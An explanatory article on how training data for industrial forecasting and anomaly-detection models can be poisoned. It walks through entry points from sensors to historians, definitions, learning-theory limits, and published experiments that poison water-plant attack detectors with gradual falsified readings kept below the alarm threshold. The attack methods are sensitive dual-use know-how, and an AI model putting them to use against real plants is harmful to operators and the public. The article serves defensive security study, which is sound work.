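# How Training Data for Industrial Forecasting Models Can Be Poisoned: Historians, Sensor APIs, Insiders and Outside Data

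## How does plant data become training data for a forecast?

An operational forecasting model predicts a quantity needed to run a physical operation, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, the weeks left before a pump fails, or a plant's output. Engineers build the model by fitting it to past measurements, so anyone who can change those measurements can change its predictions. Doing this deliberately is called data poisoning. An entry point is a place where someone can change data before a model learns from it. Industrial data has many entry points because it passes through several machines and people on its way from physical equipment to office computers.

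Electric grid operators, for example, have to match supply to demand at every moment, so they forecast the load (the power that customers draw) a day ahead and use the forecast to decide which generators to run each hour. California's day-ahead market requires hourly schedules by 10 AM on the previous day. Forecast errors can be large even without an attack. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) cites an outside analysis that put the error in the state grid operator's peak forecast at 3,211 megawatts (MW) during the July 2024 heat wave.

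Suppose an imaginary utility forecasts tomorrow's load, hour by hour, from past load, temperature and customer data. Most of its design can come from a real forecaster that Triebe, Passow and colleagues built with MISO, which oversees a wholesale electricity market across 15 US states, and described in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025). At 2 PM each day, their model forecasts the next 33 hours, which are the nine left in the day and all 24 of the next. Each forecast is the sum of a slow trend, repeating daily, weekly and yearly patterns, an offset for holidays, a term computed from the last 15 days of load, and a term computed from the temperature forecast. The use of customer data follows *TriForecaster* (2025), a system that has forecast load for 17 municipal grids in China since June 2024 and combines electricity and weather data with extras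 such as factories' production plans.

Those grids serve 17 cities with more than 110 million people. The grid company's experts use the forecasts for daily trading, planning and scheduling.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers usually describe an industrial network using the Purdue model, a stack of layers with physical equipment at the bottom and office computers at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with US and foreign partner agencies, puts sensors and other field devices at Level 0 and the local controllers that read them at Level 1. Level 2 holds SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, the software that control-room operators use to monitor and operate equipment. Historians, the databases that store time-stamped measurements, are at Level 3, and business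 networks are at Levels 4 and 5.

The guidance places predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3. A controller may run a small pretrained model, for instance, and a maintenance model may use the historian's pooled data. At the example utility, however, data scientists work on the business network with data from the lower levels. The guidance allows for this as well, listing analysis of operational data among the uses at Levels 4 and 5.

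The layers exist to control connections. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, advises firewall rules that stop Level 4 devices from communicating directly with Levels 0 to 2. It also describes one-way gateways, which let data out of the plant and nothing back in. These measures protect plant equipment from threats that come through the office network. They do much less to protect training data, which travels in the permitted direction, because a one-way gateway also lets false readings through.

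### Following one reading

No single instrument measures the load of a utility's whole zone, so the figure has to be calculated, partly from meters on the power lines that leave the zone. In the MISO data, as Triebe and colleagues explain, a zone's demand is the power generated there minus the power exported. If the zone generates 1,000 MW and exports 200 MW, its load is 800 MW. If an export meter shows 150 MW instead of 200 MW, the calculated load rises to 850 MW, though actual demand hasn't changed.

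Technicians who calibrate the meter can change its readings, and so can anyone who can physically reach it. NIST gives the example of a remote site with only a padlock and minimal surveillance. The meter's signal then goes to a controller, here a small computer in the substation that converts the signal to megawatts. The engineers who load the controller's settings control that conversion, and one wrong conversion factor changes every reading that follows.

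A gateway then gathers numbers from many controllers and forwards them. General Electric's *Secure Deployment Guide* (2023) for its Proficy historian calls this kind of software "collectors". Administrators can reconfigure a collector. Other machines on the network may also be able to interfere unless the owner adds protection, because the link from collector to historian has no built-in encryption or authentication. The guide suggests using IPsec, a standard protocol, to protect the link. Collectors also store readings while the historian is unreachable and send them later, so it is normal for a batch of old values to arrive late.

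The historian files each reading under a tag, the name of one measurement series. Collectors write most of the readings, but people and other programs can write them too. General Electric lists separate roles for "audited writers", whose additions and changes each produce a message, and "unaudited writers", whose changes produce none. Archive administrators can modify, remove and restore whole archives. If the owner never creates the security group for a role, every user who can log in generally gets that role's rights, so General Electric supplies scripts that create the groups.

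Planners and analysts on the business network also want this data. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Historian* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and their targets, notes that many vendors therefore built ways to transfer data out so that office systems don't have to connect to the plant. The most protected layout in General Electric's guide has three historians, one in the control zone, one in a buffer zone and one on the corporate network, each pushing data to the next. The same tag then exists in three databases, so changing only the corporate copy leaves the control room's record intact.

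In the simplest layout, office users connect to a single historian in the buffer zone. General Electric warns operators not to rely on this historian for monitoring and control because it is too exposed. But if a utility trains its load forecasting model on data from this historian and schedules generators by the forecast, the exposed data still influences operations.

A scheduled job exports past load from the business copy to a file or a cloud table. The job's account can write to that file or table, and often analysts and outside contractors can too. CISA asks owners to establish where their training data is stored and who can modify it, including vendors with remote or offshore access. At this stage the utility also adds data it didn't measure itself, such as temperatures from a weather service and production plans from large customers. Its team may also bring in a downloaded dataset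 or a pretrained model.

A script then cleans the data. In *TriForecaster*, this step checks for anomalies and fills in missing values with numbers that no instrument recorded. Anyone who can edit the script can alter every row of the training set without changing the historian's records.

Cleaning usually includes summarising, and the effect of a single bad reading depends on the type of summary. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (Debnath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Dominion Energy, the main electric utility in Northern Virginia. Its historian records system load about every four seconds, and the team reduced seven years of readings, some 55 million at that rate, to 2,555 daily peaks. In an hourly average of 900 readings, one reading that was 900 MW too high would raise the average by 1 MW. A daily peak keeps only the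 highest of 21,600 readings, so a false reading higher than all the others becomes the day's load unless the quality checks catch it.

### Training, validation and retraining

The finished training set is a long list of examples. Each pairs a set of inputs $x_t$ (recent load, temperature, calendar, production plans) with the load $y_t$ that followed. Training is a search for the parameters $\theta$ that make the model's total error over those examples as small as possible:

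$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_t L\big(f_{\theta}(x_t),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model and $L$ measures how far its forecast fell from the recorded load.

A model can fit its training examples well and still forecast badly, so developers test it on data it was not trained on. Triebe and colleagues trained on data from 2018 through 2020 and tested on the first nine months of 2021. Dominion's team first compared candidate models, a stage called validation. They fitted each candidate on data up to a certain date, scored its forecasts for the period after that date, then moved the date forward and repeated. They then tested the best candidates on 365 days of data that they had not used for training or tuning. The winner, a method that combines many decision trees, had a percentage error 42.4% lower than that of a simple seasonal baseline.

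Such tests check the model against recorded data, which may be wrong. The test data comes from the same historian, through the same script, as the training data. If the export line's meter had read 50 MW low throughout both periods, the model would learn the inflated load and still score well.

Utilities retrain their forecasting models because demand changes. Triebe and colleagues expect to retrain every few days to every few weeks, and training their more detailed model, which forecasts over a hundred separate points on the grid, takes less than an hour. Dominion's model forecasts daily peaks months ahead for planning maintenance outages. An automated pipeline checks new data, retrains the model and monitors its accuracy, and the team can update and redeploy the model when accuracy falls. A run of false readings would make a good model look inaccurate, and could therefore prompt retraining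 on those same readings.

### One false value, two effects

The standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, from NIST (2025), separates attacks at the training stage from those at the deployment stage. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. In prediction-time manipulation, which NIST and most researchers call evasion, the attacker falsifies the inputs to the finished model without changing the model itself. In the formula, poisoning alters the $x_t$ and $y_t$ inside the sum and therefore $\hat{\theta}$, while prediction-time manipulation alters only the $x$ given to the model on a particular day.

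Tampering with a forecasting model's input is hard to separate from poisoning its training data, because today's input is used as training data next month. Suppose someone makes the export meter read 50 MW low from noon to 1 PM on a Tuesday. At 2 PM the model takes in a load of 850 MW for that hour instead of 800, and Wednesday's forecast may come out too high. The model itself has not changed, and this effect ends after 15 days, when the false hour drops out of the input window.

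But the historian still holds the value. At the next retraining, it returns as the target, or "correct" answer, for that Tuesday hour and as an input for the days after it. Triebe and colleagues make a 33-hour training forecast from every hour of the record, so one hourly value can be a target in 33 examples. If the model uses every hour of the previous 15 days, the value can also be an input in 360 more. Three years of hourly data yield about 26,000 examples, so a single false hour will hardly change the model's parameters. A false reading that recurs on every hot afternoon of a summer is more serious because the model can learn it as a pattern.

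Either effect can also occur alone. If staff correct Tuesday's reading before the next retraining, only the forecasts in between suffer. If someone backfills values from two years ago, today's forecast stays the same and the next model changes. A false temperature forecast distorts tomorrow's load forecast, but it enters training only if the utility keeps old weather forecasts and trains on them instead of on measured temperatures. (Where nobody meant a value to be wrong, the arithmetic is identical but the event is a data-quality failure, not poisoning.)

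Researchers have paid much more attention to attacks at prediction time than to attacks on training. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, reviewed work on attacks against power-grid models and attributed the imbalance to an assumption that training is secure. That is a strong assumption for a model that retrains every few days on data from all of the following sources.

| Entry point | Purdue level | Who or what can write there |
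|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0 | Technicians; anyone with physical access |
| Controller | 1 | Engineers who load its settings |
| Gateway | Usually 2 | Administrators; other machines on an unprotected link |
| Historian | 3 | Collectors; accounts with write rights; archive administrators |
| Business-network copy | 4 | The historian that feeds it; the copy's own writers and administrators |
| Export | 4–5 | The scheduled job; analysts; vendors with access |
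| Outside data and pretrained models | Outside the plant | Weather services; customers; publishers of datasets and models |
| Cleaning script and training set | 4–5 | Data scientists; the script itself |
| Retraining | 4–5 | The automated pipeline; staff who choose which data to include |

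## What separates data poisoning from ordinary bad data?

Most of the people and machines in the table above can also corrupt a training set by accident, with the same effect on the model. The cause still matters to the utility, because a saboteur can choose which records to change and can try again after engineers fix the problem.

Official definitions differ on whether intent is essential. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines a poisoning attack as one in which "an adversary interferes with a model during its training stage". In data poisoning, the adversary does this by controlling part of the training data. The report explicitly excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Its fuller description mentions inserting and modifying examples but not deleting them, although deleting every record of a cold snap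 also changes what a model learns. Defined by purpose, data poisoning means deliberately changing a model's training data to change what the model later does, which includes deleting data.

CISA and its partner agencies use the term more loosely. In their December 2025 guidance, they ask plant owners to protect their datasets from "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". Yet the same document lists data poisoning as an attack vector and poor data quality as a separate risk, and its appendix of definitions does not define poisoning. Seven months earlier, in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), six of the same agencies had drawn the line roughly where NIST does. That document uses "poisoned" to mean maliciously modified and discusses unintentional errors separately.

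The looser usage suits the first hours after someone finds bad data. An operator who sees impossible loads in the training set should stop the next retraining, even if nobody knows the cause yet. Many protections also work in both cases. For example, limits on who can edit the historian will stop both a saboteur and a careless contractor. But if every unit error counts as poisoning, nobody can tell how often attacks happen. Investigators may also stop once engineers have corrected the numbers, leaving an intruder's account active.

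NIST's usage keeps attention on the intruder, but applying it requires a finding about intent. A log may record which account changed a value but not why. An operator who finds no proof of an attack may treat the case as less urgent, even though the forecast is just as wrong.

Contamination is the presence of wrong records in training data, whatever the cause. A data-quality failure is wrong, missing or misleading data with an unintentional cause, such as a drifting sensor. An operator can find contamination by checking records against other measurements, and decide later whether it came from poisoning, a data-quality failure or something else.

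### Three tests

Three questions help to classify a suspicious change:

- Did someone make it deliberately?
- Did that person aim at what a model would learn?
- Does that person adapt to the operator's checks?

Data poisoning is a deliberate change to data, intended to affect what a model learns. Even a clumsy attack counts, whether or not the attacker adapts to defences. Such adaptation does, however, affect how long a defence will keep working.

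*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who plan around detection when they poison regression models, which predict numbers, as in load forecasting. Most earlier studies of poisoning in regression assumed that the attacker only wants to do as much damage as possible. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that a real attacker also wants to stay unnoticed, because an operator who notices may throw away the whole training set. Attacks that balanced the two aims got past existing defences, even though the simulated attacker did not know which defence was in use. In some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one.

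A faulty meter doesn't respond to checks in this way, but it can seem to. A range check removes every impossible reading, so any errors left in the data will pass that check, whether or not anyone designed them to.

The table applies the three questions to four harder cases.

| Case | Deliberate? | Aimed at a model? | Adapts to checks? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway starts sending °F instead of °C | No | No | No | Data-quality failure |
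| Staff invent inspection readings to pass an audit | Yes | No | Yes, to the auditor's | Contamination, not poisoning |
| "Normal" data for an attack detector contains traces of an intruder | The intrusion was | Usually not | Perhaps | Contamination, usually not poisoning |
| A factory changes its real consumption to distort later forecasts | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Poisoning with true readings |

The unit error is the easiest to classify. It is a data-quality failure, though its effects can be dramatic, as when a 30 °C afternoon enters the record as 86. NSA lists a change of units, such as from miles to kilometres, among the causes of data drift, which is a change over time in the data a model receives compared with its training data. Drift is therefore the effect of the data-quality failure.

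Staff who invent inspection readings to satisfy an auditor make the numbers look plausible, so they will pass most automatic checks. A maintenance model that later trains on them may learn that worn machines are healthy. This case falls between poisoning and a data-quality failure, because the falsification had a purpose but nobody meant to influence a model. It becomes poisoning if a manager finds out that the model learns from these readings and keeps inventing them so that it will postpone expensive repairs.

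Intrusion traces are a problem for software that learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If an intruder was already in the network while the operator recorded the "normal" period, the software may learn to accept the intruder's activity. The intruder probably came to steal or disrupt something and contaminated the training data only as a side effect. But as Vassilev and colleagues explain, operators often retrain such detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift. An attacker can exploit this by shaping the training data so that a later attack goes unnoticed. Only this deliberate shaping would be poisoning, though the records could look much the same in both cases.

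In the factory's case, every meter reads correctly, so there is no wrong record to find. The nearest category in NIST's taxonomy is clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples but someone else labels them. For instance, attackers can submit files to a security service whose antivirus tools decide which ones are malicious. Similarly, the factory controls its consumption, but the utility's own meter records it. A factory that moves its consumption to cheaper hours just to save money is not poisoning the data, even if the forecast becomes less accurate.

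### Random errors and chosen errors

Learning theory helps explain why deliberately chosen errors can do more harm than random ones. The main results concern classification, in which a model picks a category instead of predicting a number. For example, a maintenance model might predict, yes or no, whether a pump will fail within 30 days. The recorded answer for each past case is its label.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied labels that flip at random. Each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of all the others, and the learner chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Consider a rule that gives the wrong answer for a fraction $d$ of pumps. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

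$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

If 20% of labels are wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of them, and a rule that is wrong about 5% of pumps disagrees with 23%. With enough records, the learner can detect that gap of three percentage points and choose the better rule. If 45% of labels are wrong, the gap shrinks to half a point. The number of records needed to guarantee success grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the learner needs about 36 times as many. At 50% the gap disappears because each label is no more informative than a coin flip, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains. Any rate below 50% is tolerable in principle, although finding the best rule can take an impractical amount of computing.

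A learner gets this protection only if it relies on large samples. The textbook chapter describes an algorithm that permanently drops part of its rule after a single contrary example, so one wrong label can ruin its result. One bad reading can distort a daily peak in the same way. Angluin and Laird also assumed that only the labels are unreliable, so their guarantee does not cover a noisy line that garbles the inputs as well.

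Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a much worse kind of error, in which each record has a fixed chance of being replaced by an adversary. The adversary can write anything in its place and knows both the true rule and the state of the learning algorithm. They proved that a learner can keep its error below a target $\varepsilon$ only if that chance is below $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For a target of 5%, the limit is about 4.8%.

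A simplified version of their proof shows where this limit comes from. Suppose 5% of pumps have an unusual vibration, and the learner has to work out whether such pumps fail. Among 1,000 true records, 50 are of pumps with the vibration, all of which failed. The adversary adds 50 false records of pumps that had the vibration and kept running, so 4.8% of the 1,050 records are now false.

The learner now has 50 records on each side. It would have the same 1,050 records if pumps with the vibration really kept running and the adversary had invented the failures, so no algorithm can tell which situation is real. More data doesn't help, because false records arrive in the same proportion. Whichever answer the learner picks, it will be wrong about 5% of pumps in one of the two situations. Random flips at the same rate would change only two or three of the 50 true labels, and the majority would still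 be right.

Kearns and Li also showed that, for any finite set of rules and a large enough sample, a rule with close to the fewest disagreements with the data will still meet the target if the adversary's share is below $\varepsilon/4$, which is 1.25% here. The limit can be far stricter when the learner sees only one kind of example, as an attack detector does when it trains only on normal operation. For a rule that requires some combination of $n$ yes-or-no conditions to hold, the tolerable rate is below $\varepsilon/(n-1)$. With 21 conditions and a 5% target, that limit is 0.25%, so even a few traces of an intruder in the training data could matter.

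Kearns and Li's "malicious" errors can come from hardware faults or bursts of errors from broken transmission equipment, as well as from an attacker. They assumed the worst case because they saw no good reason to expect real errors to be well behaved. The theorem is therefore about how harmful a pattern of errors can be, whether an attacker or a fault produces it.

An attacker who can edit a historian may gain a further advantage from choosing which records to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversary who can corrupt only a random selection of records with one who sees the whole dataset before choosing. Choosing the records makes the adversary essentially no stronger against efficient algorithms that must work for every possible distribution of inputs. If the distribution is fixed, however, the advantage can be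 arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The proof of this second result uses functions built for the purpose, so it doesn't predict how large the advantage would be at a utility.

### Twenty wrong hours

These limits don't carry over directly to a load forecast, because a recorded load can be wrong by any amount, while a yes-or-no label can only be right or wrong. But a simple regression shows the same contrast between random and chosen errors, and the effects of each are easy to calculate.

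Suppose the utility has 1,000 hourly records from one summer and fits a straight line that predicts load from temperature. The temperatures have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 5 °C. In 20 of the hours, the recorded load is 100 MW too high. In ordinary least-squares fitting, the slope of the line then changes by

$$\Delta b = \frac{100 \times \sum_{\text{wrong hours}} (T_i - \bar{T})}{\sum_{\text{all hours}} (T_i - \bar{T})^2}$$

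where $T_i$ is the temperature in hour $i$ and $\bar{T}$ is the average. The bottom of the fraction is 1,000 × 5², or 25,000. The top depends on which hours are wrong.

If the 20 hours are random, some are warmer than average and some cooler, so their differences from the average mostly cancel. The sum of the differences is typically about √20 × 5, or 22 °C, above or below zero. That shifts the slope by about 100 × 22 / 25,000, or 0.09 MW per degree.

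If the errors fall on the 20 hottest hours, their effects on the slope add up. When temperatures follow a bell curve, the hottest 2% of hours average 12.1 °C above the mean, so their deviations sum to 20 × 12.1, or 242 °C. The slope rises by 100 × 242 / 25,000, or 0.97 MW per degree, almost eleven times as much.

Both sets of errors also raise the average recorded load by 20 × 100 / 1,000, or 2 MW, which raises the whole line. On a day 12 °C above average, the chosen errors make the forecast too high by 2 + 12 × 0.97, or about 14 MW, while the random errors typically make it 1 to 3 MW too high.

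Collecting more data helps only in the random case. With 100,000 records, 2% of them wrong, the typical effect of random errors on the slope falls to about 0.009 MW per degree. If the errors are always in the hottest 2% of hours, the effect stays at 0.97. (The 2 MW rise in the average remains either way, because all the errors are in the same direction.)

In regression, the share of wrong records does not reliably indicate the damage. One record that is 2,000 MW too high, in an hour 12.1 °C above average, would move the slope by the same 0.97. That is 0.1% of the data, far below the 4.8% limit for classification. But a utility with a typical load of 800 MW would easily catch such a reading with a range check. This is one reason an attacker who worries about detection might prefer many small changes, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue.

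### Harmful faults and clumsy attackers

Many faults are not random, and these can distort a model as much as a well-informed attacker can. Suppose the export meter's electronics overheat, and it reads 100 MW too low in the 20 hottest hours. As in the earlier example, this makes the recorded load 100 MW too high in those hours. The slope rises by 0.97 MW per degree, the same as under the attack. Conversely, an attacker who picks 20 hours without looking at the temperature will usually achieve no more than a random fault.

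Other faults can do much more damage than the attack. Suppose the true load is 800 MW at the average temperature and rises by 20 MW per degree, so that it is 1,040 MW on a day 12 °C above average. If a wrong conversion factor makes every recorded load 10% too high, the fitted slope becomes 22 MW per degree and the forecast for that day is 1,144 MW.

Random errors can also be harmful if they are in the temperature instead of the load, because they spread the points sideways and flatten the fitted line. If the thermometer's random error has a standard deviation of 2 °C, the slope shrinks to 20 × 25/(25 + 4), or about 17.2. More data won't correct this. With an accurate temperature forecast for the hot day, the model predicts about 1,007 MW, 33 MW too low.

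| Cause | Change in slope (MW per °C) | Forecast error on the hot day (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker picks the 20 hottest hours | +0.97 | +14 |
| Meter overheats in the 20 hottest hours | +0.97 | +14 |
| Attacker picks 20 hours blindly | About 0.09 either way | Typically +1 to +3 |
| Random glitches raise 20 hours | About 0.09 either way | Typically +1 to +3 |
| Conversion factor is 10% too high | +2 | +104 |
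| Thermometer has random errors | −2.8 | −33 |

An operator therefore cannot tell from the size of the damage whether someone caused it on purpose. The speed of a change is not conclusive either. NSA advises that gradual changes are more likely to be data drift, and that abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to come from someone trying to compromise the model. But a change of units, which NSA counts as drift, is abrupt, and an attacker who fears detection has good reason to avoid sudden jumps. The operator needs evidence beyond the data values, such as a record of who could change them and when they did so.

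## Can false readings enter at the sensor?

An access log shows who changed a stored value, but it doesn't help if the value was false when the plant first recorded it. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) list several ways to falsify a reading at its source. The easiest is to change the sensor's surroundings, which requires physical access but no password. If someone warms the air around a thermometer, as may have happened at a Paris airport, the thermometer correctly reports the temperature of the warmed air.

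An attacker needs a technician's tools or login to change a sensor's calibration, and the error then affects every reading until someone recalibrates the sensor. An attacker can also reprogram or replace the sensor, or send a false signal over its cable or wireless link.

To falsify readings in the controller, an attacker usually needs an engineer's software and login, or must break into the controller's network. That access is harder to get than access to a sensor, but one controller often reads many sensors, so the attacker could falsify many readings at once. The attacker may also be able to have the controller run the equipment on the true reading while reporting a false one. If the sensor itself sends the false reading, the controller acts on it, and the plant's reaction may expose the attack.

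| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Would a signature made inside the sensor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | The area around the sensor | No |
| Calibration or sensor software | The sensor, or a technician's login | No |
| The sensor itself, by replacement | The sensor | Yes, if the new one lacks the secret key |
| Cable or wireless signal | The cable, or radio range | Yes |
| Controller settings or program | An engineer's access, or the control network | Only if someone can check the sensor's original signed reading |

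Encryption and digital signatures further along the route cannot help with any of these. A signature added at the gateway proves only that a number hasn't changed since the gateway signed it. If the export meter reads 150 MW instead of 200, the gateway signs 150, and the historian can confirm that the gateway sent 150. Many industrial sensors cannot sign their own readings, because they report by varying an electric current.

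### Poisoning a detector through one sensor

The main experiments on poisoning through a sensor are in three papers by Moshe Kravchik, Asaf Shabtai and colleagues. The experiments target an attack detector that learns what normal operation looks like and retrains on live plant data.

Suppose an attacker wants a water tank to overflow, and plans to make its level sensor read low so that the controller keeps the inflow running. A good detector would flag those readings, so the attacker starts with milder false readings from the same sensor, and each retraining lets slightly worse ones pass undetected.

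The detector in these papers is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short run of readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. In the later papers, it raises an alarm when

$$\min_{k}\,\max_{i}\,\lvert \hat{x}_{k,i}-x_{k,i}\rvert > \tau$$

where $x_{k,i}$ is the reading of sensor $i$ at time $k$, $\hat{x}_{k,i}$ is the reconstruction, and $\tau$ is the threshold. In words, at every moment in the detection window, at least one sensor's reading must differ from its reconstruction by more than $\tau$. The usual threshold was 0.2, on a scale where a sensor's normal range is 1. If a tank's level normally varies by a metre, that is an error of 20 cm. A reading that the detector reconstructs 50 cm too high would set off the alarm, while one with an error of 15 cm would pass and enter the training data. The retrained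 detector may then expect lower levels, so the next false reading can be lower still.

The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the detector's design, learned parameters and retraining schedule but controls only one sensor. The detector is retrained only on readings that raised no alarm, so the poisoned readings must not trigger one. The poisoned detector also must not start raising false alarms on normal data, because that could make the operator suspicious.

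Two algorithms generated the poison. Interpolation moves from normal readings towards the planned false ones, taking the largest steps that raise no alarm. Back-gradient optimisation runs training backwards to calculate how a small change in the poison would alter the trained detector. It then adjusts the poison so that the detector reconstructs the planned attack more accurately.

### What changed after the first paper

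All three papers use data from SWaT, a scaled-down, six-stage water-treatment plant in Singapore. The dataset contains 51 sensor and equipment signals, recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten attacks that falsified a sensor, and neither algorithm could hide any of them at full size.

They then tried smaller versions, and four of the ten got through. One of these was so mild that the detector missed it even without poisoning. Halving the threshold stopped that one, and adding two related signals to the detector's inputs stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

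A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that poisoning usually worked. They tried seven of the ten attacks against detectors that looked at 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time, for 28 combinations. Interpolation succeeded in 25 of them and back-gradient optimisation in 20. Successful attacks took between 1 and 39 poisoning samples (falsified stretches of readings).

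The algorithms were essentially the same as before, and the biggest change was in the attacks. The 2020 paper used the false values recorded during the real attacks, which were often far outside anything in the training data. One level sensor's false reading reached 1.814, when the highest value in training was 1.0. The researchers had no access to the plant and didn't know what the true levels had been. In 2021 they re-created the attacks by making similar changes to normal data. These changes were still large, at 83% to 100% of the sensor's normal range. The researchers had left out three attacks on flow and pressure sensors, including the two with the most extreme values.

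The detector also changed. The 2021 version was trained to a lower error, had limits on its output, and mixed old and new data differently at each retraining. Neither paper tests these changes separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

The 2021 results also show that giving a detector related signals is not a dependable defence on its own. For two attacks on the plant's first tank, the 2021 detector used the same four signals that had blocked the poisoning a year earlier: the tank's level, its inflow, a valve and a pump. This time interpolation succeeded in both cases, however many readings the detector looked at.

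*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to two water-distribution datasets and a simulated chemical plant. The attacker still controlled one sensor.

| Data | What the researchers tried | Interpolation | Back-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, water treatment | 7 attacks, 4 detector settings | 25 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
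| BATADAL, simulated water network | 1 type of attack, 4 settings | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| WADI, scaled-down water network | 1 attack, 4 settings | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Tennessee Eastman, running simulation of a chemical plant | 4 attacks, 1 setting | 4 of 4 | Not tried |

The chemical plant is the most realistic test because its equipment reacts to the false readings. In one attack, a sensor overstated the flow out of a vessel called the separator. The controller closed a valve to compensate, and liquid built up. When the false readings stopped, the valve opened. The surge pushed the next vessel past its safety limit and shut down the plant.

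Poisoning can cause such a shutdown before the attacker is ready. The researchers therefore used data from many simulated attacks to train two extra models, one to predict how the other signals would respond and one to predict shutdowns. With these models, 4 to 11 poisoning samples were enough. After poisoning, three of the four attacks raised no alarm, and the fourth raised one only just before the shutdown. A real attacker would need a similarly good model of the plant. The researchers could not use back-gradient optimisation in the running simulation because it was too erratic on this plant's signals.

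The attacker's knowledge of the detector also mattered. In tests on artificial signals, poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 settings against a detector with a different network design, though it made the attack look less abnormal. Using two detectors at once made poisoning much harder. One attack needed 8 poison samples against a detector that looked at 2 readings at a time, 5 against one that looked at 22, and 62 against the pair. A lower threshold also helped the defense, and on SWaT it could be cut from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.

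An attacker may not need access to every sensor. *Demonstrating Data Poisoning Attacks on ML Models with Multi-Sensor Inputs* (Maisuria, Ohsita and Murata, 2024) studied a detector for one SWaT stage with 13 signals. The attacker knew the detector and could read and alter only some of its inputs, but still lowered its anomaly scores. Stronger poison worked better but was more likely to set off the detector.

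### How related sensors limit an attacker

Physical laws connect many of a plant's measurements. If a tank with a floor area of 10 m² takes in 30 m³ of water an hour and lets out 20 m³, its level rises by a metre an hour. If an attacker makes the level sensor show no change, after 12 minutes its reading will be 20 cm below the level calculated from the flow meters. To hide this, the attacker must also make the inflow meter read 20 m³ an hour, which may then conflict with the reading from another meter upstream. An attacker who controls every sensor around the tank can make all the readings consistent.

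An autoencoder can learn such relationships only from data, so poisoned data can change the ones it learns. That may be why one sensor was enough to poison Kravchik's detectors even when they included related signals. Retraining doesn't change a fixed calculation of water in minus water out.

Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, measured how much a fixed law limits the effect of false sensor readings. They used data from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne and the rule that people who walk into a junction must also leave it, allowing for buildings and transit stops. Their simulated attacker had full knowledge of the detection system and falsified live readings, not training data. By falsifying one counter's readings, the attacker could distort the estimated foot traffic by 9.4% without the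 rule and 4.3% with it, a reduction of 54%. With 20 counters, the distortion was 62.8% without the rule, and the rule reduced it by only 19%.

The benefit depended on using the real street map. With the same five falsified counters, the reduction was 39% with the real map and 9% when the researchers linked counters by distance instead.

An attacker can often falsify more than one sensor. Backup sensors protect against faults, but Kravchik and colleagues point out that they usually share a location, physical protection and a supplier, so an attacker who reaches one may reach them all. Each stage of SWaT has one controller, so an attacker who takes it over can falsify the whole stage consistently. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the attacker knows the true model of the system and alters the sensor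 data that engineers use to design a controller. The attack can make the controlled system unstable without changing the score from a standard statistical check.

Checks also miss many attacks where instruments are sparse or changes are small. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which rules derived from SWaT data flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. The rules missed attacks on stages without meters and changes within normal noise. In the tank example, a 1% error in the inflow meter is 0.3 m³ an hour, so a false drift of 3 cm an hour in the level could look like meter error.

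Poisoning tends to be gradual, which makes it harder to detect. When Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues increased a false reading slowly over 30 days, their best detector took a median of 79 hours to detect it and missed 26% of cases within a week. It detected replayed old readings in 15 hours and missed 3%. Operators can't treat every slow change as hostile, because readings also change slowly as pumps wear out. For this reason, the poisoning rule in *BALLAST* (2026), a defence for industrial control systems, responds only to abrupt changes.

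The most useful related sensor for checking the utility's export meter may be the neighbouring utility's meter at the other end of the line, if it has one. The two readings should match apart from small losses, so an attacker who wants a reading of 150 MW to look right would have to falsify equipment at both companies.

### From detectors to forecasts

Like these detectors, forecasting models learn to reproduce measurements by minimising an error, and they retrain on recent data from the plant. These are the similarities that matter most for poisoning. A forecaster may be easier to poison in one respect, because its pipeline may reject only impossible values, whereas Kravchik's attacker had to get every false reading past the detector.

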